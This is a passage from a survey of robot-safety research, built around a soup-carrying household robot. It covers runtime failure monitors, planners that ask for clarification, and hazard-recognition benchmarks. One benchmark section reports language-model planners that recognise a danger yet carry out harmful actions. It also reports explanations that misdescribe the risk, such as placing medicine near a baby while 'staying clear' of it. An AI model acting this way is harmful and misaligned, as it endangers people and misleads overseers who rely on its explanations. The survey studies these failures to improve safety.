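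Event-triggered reassessment has the same gap. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir acknowledge that it assumes the robot can detect and understand the obstacle. In their live tests, the robot's camera identified the box by printed tags. Without such tags, a robot might not distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size.

A robot with no concept of a wet floor may still be able to detect its physical effects. The wheels may turn further than the robot moves, and software can detect that mismatch. However, the first slip may spill the soup the robot is carrying. A designer could have the robot brake once on its way to the stove, while its gripper is still empty, and cancel the trip if it slides. This test works only if the route to the stove crosses the wet patch. Otherwise someone has to tell the robot, and the person who mopped the floor can put the kitchen off limits until it is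 dry.

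## Predicting that a learned policy is about to fail

A robot can start a task well within its competence and still fail partway through. One slightly wrong movement produces an image a little unlike those in the training data, which makes the next movement worse, and the errors build up. A runtime failure monitor is meant to detect this while failure can still be avoided. Several times a second, it computes a score from the latest images, the planned movements or the policy's internal features and compares it with a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs. Published monitors differ in what they score and in whether their designers must first record failures.

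### Plans that keep changing

A policy that outputs chunks of actions often carries out only the first part of each chunk before it plans again. The unused part of the old plan overlaps in time with the start of the new one, so software can compare the two. Suppose the soup robot plans to pass the child on her left, half a second later on her right, and then on her left again. Each plan may be fine by itself, but a robot that keeps switching between them may drive into her.

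Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score called STAC in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. At every step, the software samples many plans instead of one, because two single plans can differ by chance when both sides of the child are free. It measures how far the new set of plans differs from the previous set and adds this difference to a running total. The threshold is the total that only 5% of successful runs exceeded.

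In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC classified 96% of runs correctly. Detectors of unfamiliar images raised an alarm on every run with an altered box, although the robots succeeded in 41% of them. But STAC misses failures in which the policy makes the same mistake consistently. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the task is progressing. The combined system, Sentinel, caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

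The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they assume that a robot that stalls or drifts off course does not need immediate intervention. That assumption is reasonable for a robot pushing a chair through an empty room, but a policy that steers hot soup steadily towards a child is also consistent, and it would need to be stopped immediately.

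A cheaper check needs no extra samples. VLA-FAIL, the monitor by Seligmann and colleagues, compares only the single plan that the policy produces anyway at each step. It divides the mismatch by the arm's planned speed, since a disagreement of 2 cm matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. Then it smooths the result:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest mismatch

Smoothing keeps one harmless change of plan from causing an alarm, but it also delays real alarms. After a sudden and lasting mismatch, the score takes seven updates to get halfway to its new level.

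VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this score or its novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance, crosses a threshold. On the real task with blocks, the combination scored 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the consistency check alone and 0.73 for the novelty score alone. With a different policy on a task with a drawer, it scored 0.91, slightly more than either signal alone. The combination loses some accuracy where one signal is clearly better, but it gives some protection to a designer who doesn't know in advance which signal will work.

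### Departures from successful runs

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how varied failures can be even on a simple task. One policy that had learned to put a square on a peg dropped the square early, dropped it late, never picked it up, or left it tilted in one of three ways. Collecting examples of everything that could go wrong in a kitchen would be impossible, so the paper's system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs.

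Its best score comes from a network that learns to turn features from successful runs into numbers that follow a standard bell curve. An unfamiliar scene tends to produce some numbers much larger than a familiar one does, so the sum of their squares measures how unusual the scene is. The threshold changes during the task because the normal score does too.

The team tested FAIL-Detect on real robots that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. In some runs the towel started crumpled next to a spatula, and in others the cleaning cloth was green, although the training data included only white and grey ones. The robots sometimes succeeded despite these changes.

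*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which adds a second signal to avoid false alarms on such runs. FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's planned movements are also uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to imitate the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is good on scenes from successful runs and poor elsewhere, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score.

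FIPER measures the spread of the planned movements with entropy instead of variance. Suppose the soup robot samples 16 plans. If eight go 10 cm left and eight go 10 cm right, the variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because there are just two options. If the 16 plans are spread evenly over eight intervals between those extremes, the variance falls to about 33 cm² but the entropy rises to 3 bits. The second case is more worrying because many of the plans lead towards the child in the middle.

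Both scores cover only a recent part of the run. In the FIPER tests, Römer and colleagues found that a running total like STAC's identified failed runs mainly because those runs lasted longer, so its alarms came late. They also compared alarm rules on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The table gives averages over all five tasks, with the alarm time as a share of the longest permitted run.

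| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, constant threshold | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Both signals, time-varying threshold | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either signal, time-varying threshold | 100% | 5% | 2% |

FIPER normally uses the third rule. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 68% for STAC. These figures are probably too high for all the methods, since the team chose each method's settings by its results on the same five tasks. The simple time-varying threshold also has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, and about a third of the successful runs triggered one.

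Requiring two signals reduces false alarms, but it also delays real ones and misses more failures. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either signal when a failure could endanger people. With a constant threshold, a soup robot following this advice might raise an alarm on more than half of its successful trips. A family could tolerate that only if the robot reacted mildly, for example by slowing down.

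### Learning from failed runs

A designer who has recordings of failures can train a classifier on them. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) plotted the internal features of a VLA during ten simulated household tasks. Features from failing runs gathered in one region, which the paper calls the "failure zone", even across different tasks. In one run, the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and the features moved into that region.

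SAFE is a small network that learns to recognise the zone from successful and failed runs. It was tested on four combinations of policy and simulator. The version that did better on new tasks had an average AUROC of 0.78 on those tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best distance-based novelty score. On the tasks SAFE was trained on, both methods averaged 0.81.

The training runs need labels, and it is much easier to record whether a run failed than when it began to fail. But a failure label on the whole run also covers the early part, where nothing had gone wrong yet. Temporal difference calibration addresses this problem too.

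*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes a way to find the bad moments without marking them by hand. The method assumes that the worst moment of a failed run should score higher than the worst moment of a successful one:

penalty = max(0, margin − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

With a margin of 1 and highest scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.5, and training pushes the two scores further apart. A second penalty uses the sharpest rise in the score within each failed run, and pushes the average after that point above the average before it. Treating every moment of a failed run alike, with all other settings unchanged, lowered balanced accuracy by 19 percentage points for the OpenVLA policy. The finished monitor needs about a millisecond per step. A vision-language model applied to the same runs took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate (71% compared with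 84%).

Podolinsky and colleagues object to training on anything that happens after the failure. A network trained on recordings of the bowl on the floor learns what a failed trip looks like, but the robot needs to recognise a trip that is about to fail. They therefore cut the recording of each failed run at the moment the failure began and trained only on what came before. A vision-language model marked these moments for about one cent per failed run, so precise labels may no longer be as expensive as other researchers assume.

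### ReAP: predicting what a movement will do

These monitors judge the current scene or the policy's current state. But the same scene can be safe or dangerous depending on what the robot does next. When the soup robot stands a metre from the child, one movement may carry the bowl past her while another tips it towards her. ReAP, published in October 2026 by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, scores the proposed movement before the robot makes it. It works as follows:

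1. An existing image network turns the camera images into features. A smaller network compresses them into a summary of 256 numbers, and a final layer turns the summary into a risk between 0 and 1.
2. The team trains this detector knowing only whether each run succeeded. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run. In a failed run of T images, numbered from 0, it rises evenly from 0 to 1, so the target for image t is t/(T − 1).
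3. The team then freezes the detector and trains a predictor. It receives the current summary and the movement that the policy proposes, and outputs the summary it expects after the movement. Recorded runs supply the real later image for comparison.
4. The detector's final layer scores the predicted summary in the same way as a real one. The result is the risk after the proposed movement.
5. Successful runs that the team kept out of training supply one threshold for the current risk and another for the predicted risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold.

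The rising target in step 2 is a rough guess. If the soup spills a fifth of the way through a failed run, the target is only 0.2 then, even though the failure has already happened. But the rising target still avoids labelling the normal start of a failed run as certain failure.

ReAP is fast enough to run alongside a policy. Its detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and its predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy π0.5 takes to plan a movement. FIPER takes about 225 milliseconds in total because it has to sample many plans.

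Other researchers built similar predictors in 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, Foresight predicts future scenes with a network pretrained on video, and ContactGuard checks the predicted result of a grasp just before the gripper closes.

### Accuracy and time in one number

Balanced accuracy ignores when the alarm comes. A monitor could score 100% by waiting until the soup is on the floor. Römer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms, and Liu and colleagues use a version of it:

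time-weighted accuracy = ½ × [Σ (1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) / number of failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm]

The sum covers the failures that the monitor catches, where tᵢ is the time of the first alarm and Tᵢ is the length of the run. An alarm a quarter of the way through a failed run counts as 0.75, and a missed failure counts as 0. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or if it raises one at the start of every run.

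The table compares monitors for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues report both accuracies and the number of failures caught. The false alarm rates and alarm times are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Average alarm in caught failures | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
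|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's score | 30% | 24% | 37% of the run | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | 73% of the run | 0.808 | 0.559 |
| SAFE | 49% | 12% | 27% of the run | 0.687 | 0.622 |
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 17% of the run | 0.770 | 0.701 |

FIPER has the highest balanced accuracy because it rarely raises a false alarm during a successful run, which outweighs the failures it misses. But its alarms come so late that each failure it catches counts for only about 0.27 on average, so its time-weighted accuracy is (0.68 × 0.27 + 0.93)/2, or about 0.56. ReAP has the highest time-weighted accuracy. Each failure it catches counts for about 0.83, which gives (0.81 × 0.83 + 0.73)/2, or 0.70.

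An early alarm is valuable when a robot is carrying hot soup, but ReAP would also interrupt more than one in four trips that would have gone well. This is partly because it raises an alarm when either threshold is crossed. The false alarm rate allowed for each threshold averaged 15% in these tests, and using two thresholds can produce up to twice as many false alarms.

FIPER was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it needs many sampled plans. OpenVLA normally outputs a single movement, so Liu and colleagues had to generate artificial alternatives. SAFE's result depended heavily on its training target. With the rising target that ReAP uses, SAFE's time-weighted accuracy was 0.622 and its balanced accuracy was 0.687. With a simpler target that marks every moment of a failed run as failure, its time-weighted accuracy fell to 0.498 and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.797. The comparison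 also omits VLA-FAIL and the method from *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, so it does not establish that ReAP is the best monitor available.

ReAP also had the highest time-weighted accuracy in three other simulated settings, though its lead was sometimes small. With the policy π0 on LIBERO-10, for example, it scored 0.780 and SAFE scored 0.758. On a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs per task, ReAP did best at stacking plates and picking up cubes, while SAFE did slightly better at folding cloth (0.624 against 0.603). The team recorded these alarms without letting them affect the robot, so the tests don't show whether acting on them would have prevented any failures.

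Adding ReAP's predictor to its detector raised the score for OpenVLA from 0.671 to 0.701, and the predictor alone scored 0.683. When the team swapped the proposed movement for one from another run of the same task, the predictor's score fell to 0.618, so it does use the movement. But it forecasts only the result of the next short movement, one control step ahead with OpenVLA and ten with the other policies. With π0, the predictor scored 0.745 at one step, 0.755 at ten and 0.736 at thirty, so forecasting further than ten steps ahead has not helped so far.

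### How early the warning comes

An alarm can come early in a run but still too late to prevent the failure. If the bowl slips three seconds into a 30-second trip, an alarm at six seconds scores 0.8 on the time-weighted measure but cannot prevent the spill. To identify such late alarms, researchers need to know when each failure began.

Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began in LIBERO-10. With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came on average 8% of the run's length before the estimated start of the failure. FIPER's came 49% of the run's length after it, so in this test FIPER mostly detected failures already under way. With π0, ReAP's alarms came on average 4.5% of the run's length before the start, and SAFE's came about 2% after it.

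A failed run in these tests lasted 535 steps, so a lead of 8% is about 43 steps. At 20 steps a second, the rate Podolinsky and colleagues give for a related set of tasks, that is roughly two seconds, which would be enough for a robot to slow down or start lowering the bowl. But the lead is an average over the failures ReAP caught, so some alarms may have come after the failure began, and ReAP raised no alarm for 19% of failures.

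The average lead can also give a false impression when a monitor catches few failures. With OpenVLA, one version of SAFE had an average lead of 10% of the run, longer than ReAP's, but it caught only about 12 of the 75 failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. Their score is the average share of failures caught in time across all false alarm rates up to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20%. On real robots doing tasks from the training data, their monitor scored 47.6% and SAFE scored 44.5%. Even on familiar tasks, a good monitor may not warn of many failures in time.

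### Tasks the monitor has not seen

A household robot will be asked to do tasks that its makers never recorded. FIPER and FAIL-Detect were both designed for policies that perform a single task, so their published tests don't show how well they would predict failures on unfamiliar tasks. The classifiers are meant to work across tasks, but their results have been mixed.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports the most encouraging figures. On LIBERO-10 tasks missing from its training data, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 83% with OpenVLA and 89% with π0, about the same as on familiar tasks. On a real arm, it reached 91% on new tasks with cubes and 97% on new kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. But on a different simulated benchmark, its balanced accuracy fell from 86% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones.

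ReAP did much worse in a similar test. Liu and colleagues trained it on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it with OpenVLA on the other three. Its time-weighted accuracy was 0.568, while a monitor that never raises an alarm would score 0.5. The other monitors scored between 0.523 and 0.556, and for several of them the gap to ReAP was smaller than the variation between repetitions. Scores were this low even though the team had recalibrated the thresholds on successful runs of the new tasks. A family would have no such runs before the robot's first attempt.

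Results also depend on how new the task is. Podolinsky and colleagues held back whole skills, such as stacking objects or pushing a button. Their measure of timely detection fell from 67.8% on familiar tasks to 39.0% on tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill. SAFE scored 30.1% on those unfamiliar tasks. On real robots, the measure fell to 25.8% for a new task, barely above the 20% that random alarms scored. Like RoboMonitor, these monitors would probably need recorded failures from each new household task.

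ReAP's performance fell less when the policy was replaced than when the task changed. ReAP uses only camera images and proposed movements, so it can monitor a policy it was not trained with. Its time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.780 to 0.746 when it was trained on OpenVLA's runs and applied to π0, and from 0.701 to 0.629 when it was trained on π0's runs and applied to OpenVLA. SAFE uses a policy's internal features, which differ between policies, so a manufacturer would normally have to retrain SAFE after replacing the policy.

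### Unfinished tasks and absent people

All these studies count a run as a failure if the robot does not complete its task, usually within a time limit. This rule counts the trip that scalds the child as a success, and it can also penalise safe behaviour. If the robot waits for the child to move and runs out of time, the run counts as a failure, and every image of the robot waiting beside her becomes an example of rising risk. A monitor trained on many such runs could learn to raise alarms when the robot is being careful.

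The tests offer little evidence about risks to people. Most took place in simulation or at a table, with tasks such as sorting blocks, stacking plates and folding cloth. In the clearest case involving a person, Xu and colleagues had someone disturb the task by pulling a towel away while the robot was folding it. The monitor had to predict whether the towel would end up folded, not whether the robot might hurt the person's hand.

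The training methods would work with other labels. A designer could mark a run as failed if the bowl tilted too far or came within half a metre of a person, and record such runs with cold water and a child-sized dummy. ReAP would then estimate whether the next movement makes one of those events more likely. None of these studies trained a monitor that way, so we don't know how well one would predict a burn.

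## Checking the reasoning of a language-model planner

The monitors for learned policies do not check whether each step of the plan is sound, so they can miss a planning error such as handing a scalding bowl to a toddler. The robot has to check the plan as well to catch such errors.

### From an instruction to steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use it as a planner, engineers give it a prompt that contains an instruction such as "bring grandma her soup", a description of what the robot's vision software has detected, and a few worked examples. The model continues the text with a likely next step, such as "pick up the bowl", and a policy carries it out. The software then adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next step.

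Newer planners work from live video. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that calls a VLA or a navigation program as a tool and judges from the video when a step is complete. In Google's tests, it assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, which was better than competing models but still wrong for about 43% of frames. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which would seem to include carrying hot soup past a child.

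A planner can misread an instruction, or settle on one meaning when several are possible, for example when there are two bowls on the counter. It can rely on a false belief about the scene, such as that the soup is in the microwave when it is still on the stove. It can also produce a plan that is feasible but dangerous, such as leaving the bowl on a low table beside the child. The review *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (2025) warns that a model's false outputs accumulate as plans get longer.

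### KnowNo: acting or asking

A planner's own probabilities contain some information about ambiguity, but the probability of a sentence falls with every extra word, so long steps score worse than short ones. KnowNo, the system Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoids this problem by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. In their example, someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl stand on the counter. The scores here are invented.

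1. The language model writes four different next steps. The software labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model receives the question with its five options and has to answer with a letter. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Suppose the plastic bowl gets 0.48, the metal bowl 0.36, and the other three options 0.16 between them, with none above 0.08.
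3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold, here 0.15. Both bowls remain.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose, so here it asks which bowl to use.

Had the person said "the plastic bowl", that option might have scored 0.93, and the robot would have acted without asking.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using 400 earlier situations in which people had marked the correct option. In a failure monitor this method limits false alarms, but here it limits how often the software discards the correct option. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly more cautious than the standard formula requires, so that a target such as keeping the correct option 85% of the time would hold with 99% probability for the particular 400 situations they had collected.

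Plans with several steps need a different calibration, because each step is another chance to discard the correct option. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole plans, and scores each plan by the lowest score among its correct steps.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and the other picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, uses the same scores without calibration. It adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. The team adjusted this total so that both methods produced the same number of correct plans.

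| Test | Planner | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Most of the gain comes from letting the robot ask for help. Calibration adds control over the error rate and saves some questions, though the robot still asked in most trials, partly because the researchers had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the arm's ability to carry it out. The guarantee also held with GPT-3.5, a weaker language model that was biased towards answer options D and E. The share of correct plans stayed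 at 87%, but the system had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

KnowNo handles ambiguity much better than the other two errors. Its guarantee assumes that the description of the scene is complete and correct. If the vision software misses the plastic bowl, the metal one may be the only option left, in which case the robot will put it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If a tired parent answers "the metal one", the robot will microwave the metal bowl.

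### Introspective planning and later work

A robot's clarifying question can include unsuitable options. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, KnowNo's measures count this as a success because the right answer is among the options. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore counts three errors separately: asking when the task is clear, acting wrongly when certain, and offering unsuitable options.

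The method gives the planner examples of good reasoning. For each of 400 practice tasks, people supply the correct options and the language model explains why those options are correct. When a new instruction arrives, the software retrieves the three most similar tasks with their explanations, and the model reasons about the new case in the same way. The model can then name the suitable options directly, or the software can apply a conformal threshold as in KnowNo. The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 tasks chosen to emphasise safety, such as picking a bowl for the microwave.

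| Planner | Kept exactly the right options | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong when certain | Certain of an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 37.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| Introspective, with threshold | 58.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 1.5% |
| Introspective, direct answer | 93.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% |

The version without a guarantee did best on every measure. A designer who wants the guarantee has to accept more needless questions and more errors, at least with this model. The counts behind the percentages in the last column are too small to rank the methods: two, three and one of the 200 tasks.

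Later researchers have worked on KnowNo's weak points. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes how to train the language model itself so that fewer options pass the threshold. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticises the assumption that users always answer correctly, and proposes questions that are easier to answer. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks for comparing such methods, also mentions a variant of KnowNo that accounts for the risk of choosing wrongly, which matters in a kitchen because confusing two bowls may start a fire, while confusing two spoons is harmless.

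### Whether planners recognise danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models can identify instructions that are clear but dangerous. In the first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% on the main measure of alignment.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder second version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos of situations turning dangerous, and 164 images with a rule about the robot's body. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

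The three leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging actions, where the top score was 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the remaining risk. Accuracy at recognising risks was lower on video than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. In the image test, a model might be told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kg and then have to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. The models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the best ones struggled most with the shape and type of the robot's gripper.

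Those models are now more than a year old. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses to send unsafe commands to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. However, detecting a person is easier than recognising that a closed medicine bottle is within a baby's reach.

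Academic benchmarks present danger in different ways. SafeAgentBench runs hazardous tasks in a simulated home, but its instructions state the harm, according to *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). IS-Bench uses household tasks that can be completed safely, such as cooking and then turning off the burner. *IS-Bench* (2025) reports that even leading models struggled to reduce risks consistently, mainly because they did not notice them. Reasoning about safety made the models safer but less successful at the tasks.

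Chang and colleagues built LBJ-Bench, a benchmark of 91 simulated scenes in which completing the instruction always causes harm. In some scenes only the image reveals the danger, as when someone says "close the microwave" while a cat sits in the door's path. Twelve models controlled a robot arm through simple commands such as pick, place and refuse. In a separate test, the same models only had to answer whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table shows six of the twelve models. In the remaining trials, the robot failed for other reasons.

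| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when controlling the robot | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

The most common failure was overlooking the danger. In 49% of the harmful trials, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Models caused harm in 50% of trials when only the image revealed the danger, and in 25% when the original instruction stated it. They did worst on poisoning tasks, such as placing a medicine bottle next to a baby, which looks like ordinary tidying. They refused these tasks only 6.7% of the time and caused harm in 61% of trials. By comparison, they refused 41% of the tasks that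 would have brought something hot into contact with a person or animal.

A designer can improve these results slightly with a simple change to the prompt. When the prompt reminded the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27% to 37% and harm fell from 37% to 30%.

The policy below the planner is unlikely to catch what the planner misses. The vision-language-action models in the study almost never held still when they should have, and those that caused little harm mostly failed at the tasks. Further training on harmless demonstrations made π0.5 more capable, and its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%. The simulator doesn't model heat or poison, so "harm" here means the robot produced a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

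### Listing hazards in advance

If models overlook hazards while they act, engineers can try to identify the hazards beforehand. Red teaming means attacking a plan on purpose to find its weaknesses. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, applied it to a robot's model of its surroundings, which lists the possible situations and actions. A scripted chatbot questions a person and an AI system that stands in for the robot. Each round has three stages:

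1. The chatbot lists what could happen in each situation after each action, and the team corrects the list.
2. It challenges the assumptions behind each action: can the robot meet the conditions for it, and will it have the expected effect?
3. It asks broader questions, for instance whether independent sources describe failures in this kind of place.

The team updates the model after each stage. In the study, ChatGPT played the robot, and a researcher played the person and narrowed ChatGPT's many suggestions to two to five changes at a time. With the resulting models, a standard planning program solved 350 of 400 test problems in eight settings, including 44 of 50 in a house with curious children and pets.

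The researchers then used the results of the exercise to train a small statistical model that predicts how useful each precaution would be against the detected hazards. The robot takes the precaution with the highest predicted value. In the household trials, NASA's humanoid Valkyrie handed over a tool, slowed down when a person walked through its workspace, and requested supervision when it might hit a table.

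Valkyrie dealt with the risk in three of five household trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The failures were in detection. The robot used colour to detect some hazards and missed them under certain lighting, but whenever it did detect a hazard, it took a suitable precaution. A list made in advance can include a hazard that the planner would not have thought of, but the robot still has to detect it.

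Language models can also help engineers write such lists. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring a robot's uncertainties at the design stage. Sixteen practitioners rated its usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The study did not measure how many real hazards the tool found or missed.

### Whether a model can check itself

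The simplest self-check is a follow-up question. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) includes a prompt that shows the model its own answer and asks for its confidence as a percentage. But the question gives the model no new information about the kitchen. If the model mistook the metal bowl for a ceramic one when it planned, it will probably make the same mistake when it rates the plan.

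The results of Chang and colleagues make a better case for self-checking. GPT-6 Luna called 95.6% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked only whether they were risky, but it refused just 12.8% of them while controlling the robot. The model could evidently identify many risks that it did not act on. A designer could therefore ask it about risk in a separate call before each step and let the robot move only if the answer is no. How well this would work is unclear, because the researchers asked the question only about hazardous scenes. A model that called everything risky would have scored 100%, but the check would then block safe steps too.

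More reasoning has had mixed effects. When Chang and colleagues had the models write a short piece of reasoning before acting, the harm rate was 41.0%, compared with 39.5% without it. In the image test by Jindal and colleagues, extra reasoning reduced rule-breaking, especially in smaller models, though GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high effort. The structure of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on 200 examples to list every object in the image and mark whether each one met the rule before answering. It broke fewer rules than any other model tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before training. A model that has to list every object is less likely to overlook a baby. However, this test involved pointing at pictures, not controlling a robot.

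Outside information helps more reliably. Liang and colleagues cite research in which language models could not plan effectively through self-reflection alone but could with external verifiers. Their own results are consistent with this. Two of the methods they compared also gave the planner examples of reasoning, but the model had written these without knowing the correct answers, and they were often misleading. The better of the two was wrong in 26.1% of the cases in which it was certain, compared with 3.8% for introspective planning with direct answers.

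The outside information also has to arrive before the robot acts. Some planners act, observe the result and correct themselves, but Liang and colleagues object that a single wrong action can cause an irreversible catastrophe. A robot carrying soup needs, before it moves, information such as a temperature reading of the bowl or a geometric check of the route like the one by Yan and colleagues.

### When the explanation and the movement disagree

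A planner can describe a danger correctly and still cause the harm. With a cat in the path of the microwave door, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it when closing the door. Across all twelve models, Chang and colleagues found that the written thoughts showed awareness of a danger in 16% of harmful trials. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models that refused most often, the share was 68%, or about 48 of 71 harmful trials. In one case it placed medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". This guarded against a collision, but the danger was poisoning, and a parent who read the explanation would probably have been reassured.

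In these tests, the models wrote their thoughts after choosing their actions, so the thoughts could not have guided those actions. Introspective planning depends on a similar ability, because people supply the right answer and the model then writes reasons for it. A model could write equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

This is why a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a plan is correct. Evidence is strong only if it would look different when the plan is wrong. Suppose 90% of a planner's plans are safe, and that it gives a convincing explanation for 95% of the safe plans and 80% of the dangerous ones. After a convincing explanation, the probability that the plan is safe is

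(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80) = 91.4%

The explanation has raised the probability that the plan is safe by less than two percentage points. An independent check that passed 95% of safe plans but only 20% of dangerous ones would raise it to 97.7%.

An explanation is more useful when it contains something the robot can measure. If the planner writes that the bowl will stay at least half a metre from the child, software can calculate that distance along the planned path before the arm moves and keep measuring it during the movement.

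## Stopping, slowing down and limiting harm

If that calculation shows the bowl passing too close to the child, or if any other monitor raises an alarm, the robot has to respond. It can look again, slow down, retry the step, make a new plan, switch to a fallback or stop. Every response has a downside, even if it is only a delay, and some can hurt people.

### When to intervene

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the robot will harm someone if it carries on, the severity S of that harm, the share e of the harm that the response prevents, and the loss c that the response causes.

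expected cost of carrying on = p × S

expected cost of intervening = p × S × (1 − e) + c

Intervening has the lower expected cost when

p × S × e > c, or p > c / (S × e)

Severity is measured in interrupted trips, so a severity of 1,000 for a burn means the family would accept 1,000 interrupted trips to avoid one burn. If setting the bowl down prevents 90% of the harm, the robot should do so once p exceeds 1/(1,000 × 0.9), or about 0.11%. For a bowl of cold water with a severity of 5, the threshold is 1/(5 × 0.9), or about 22%.

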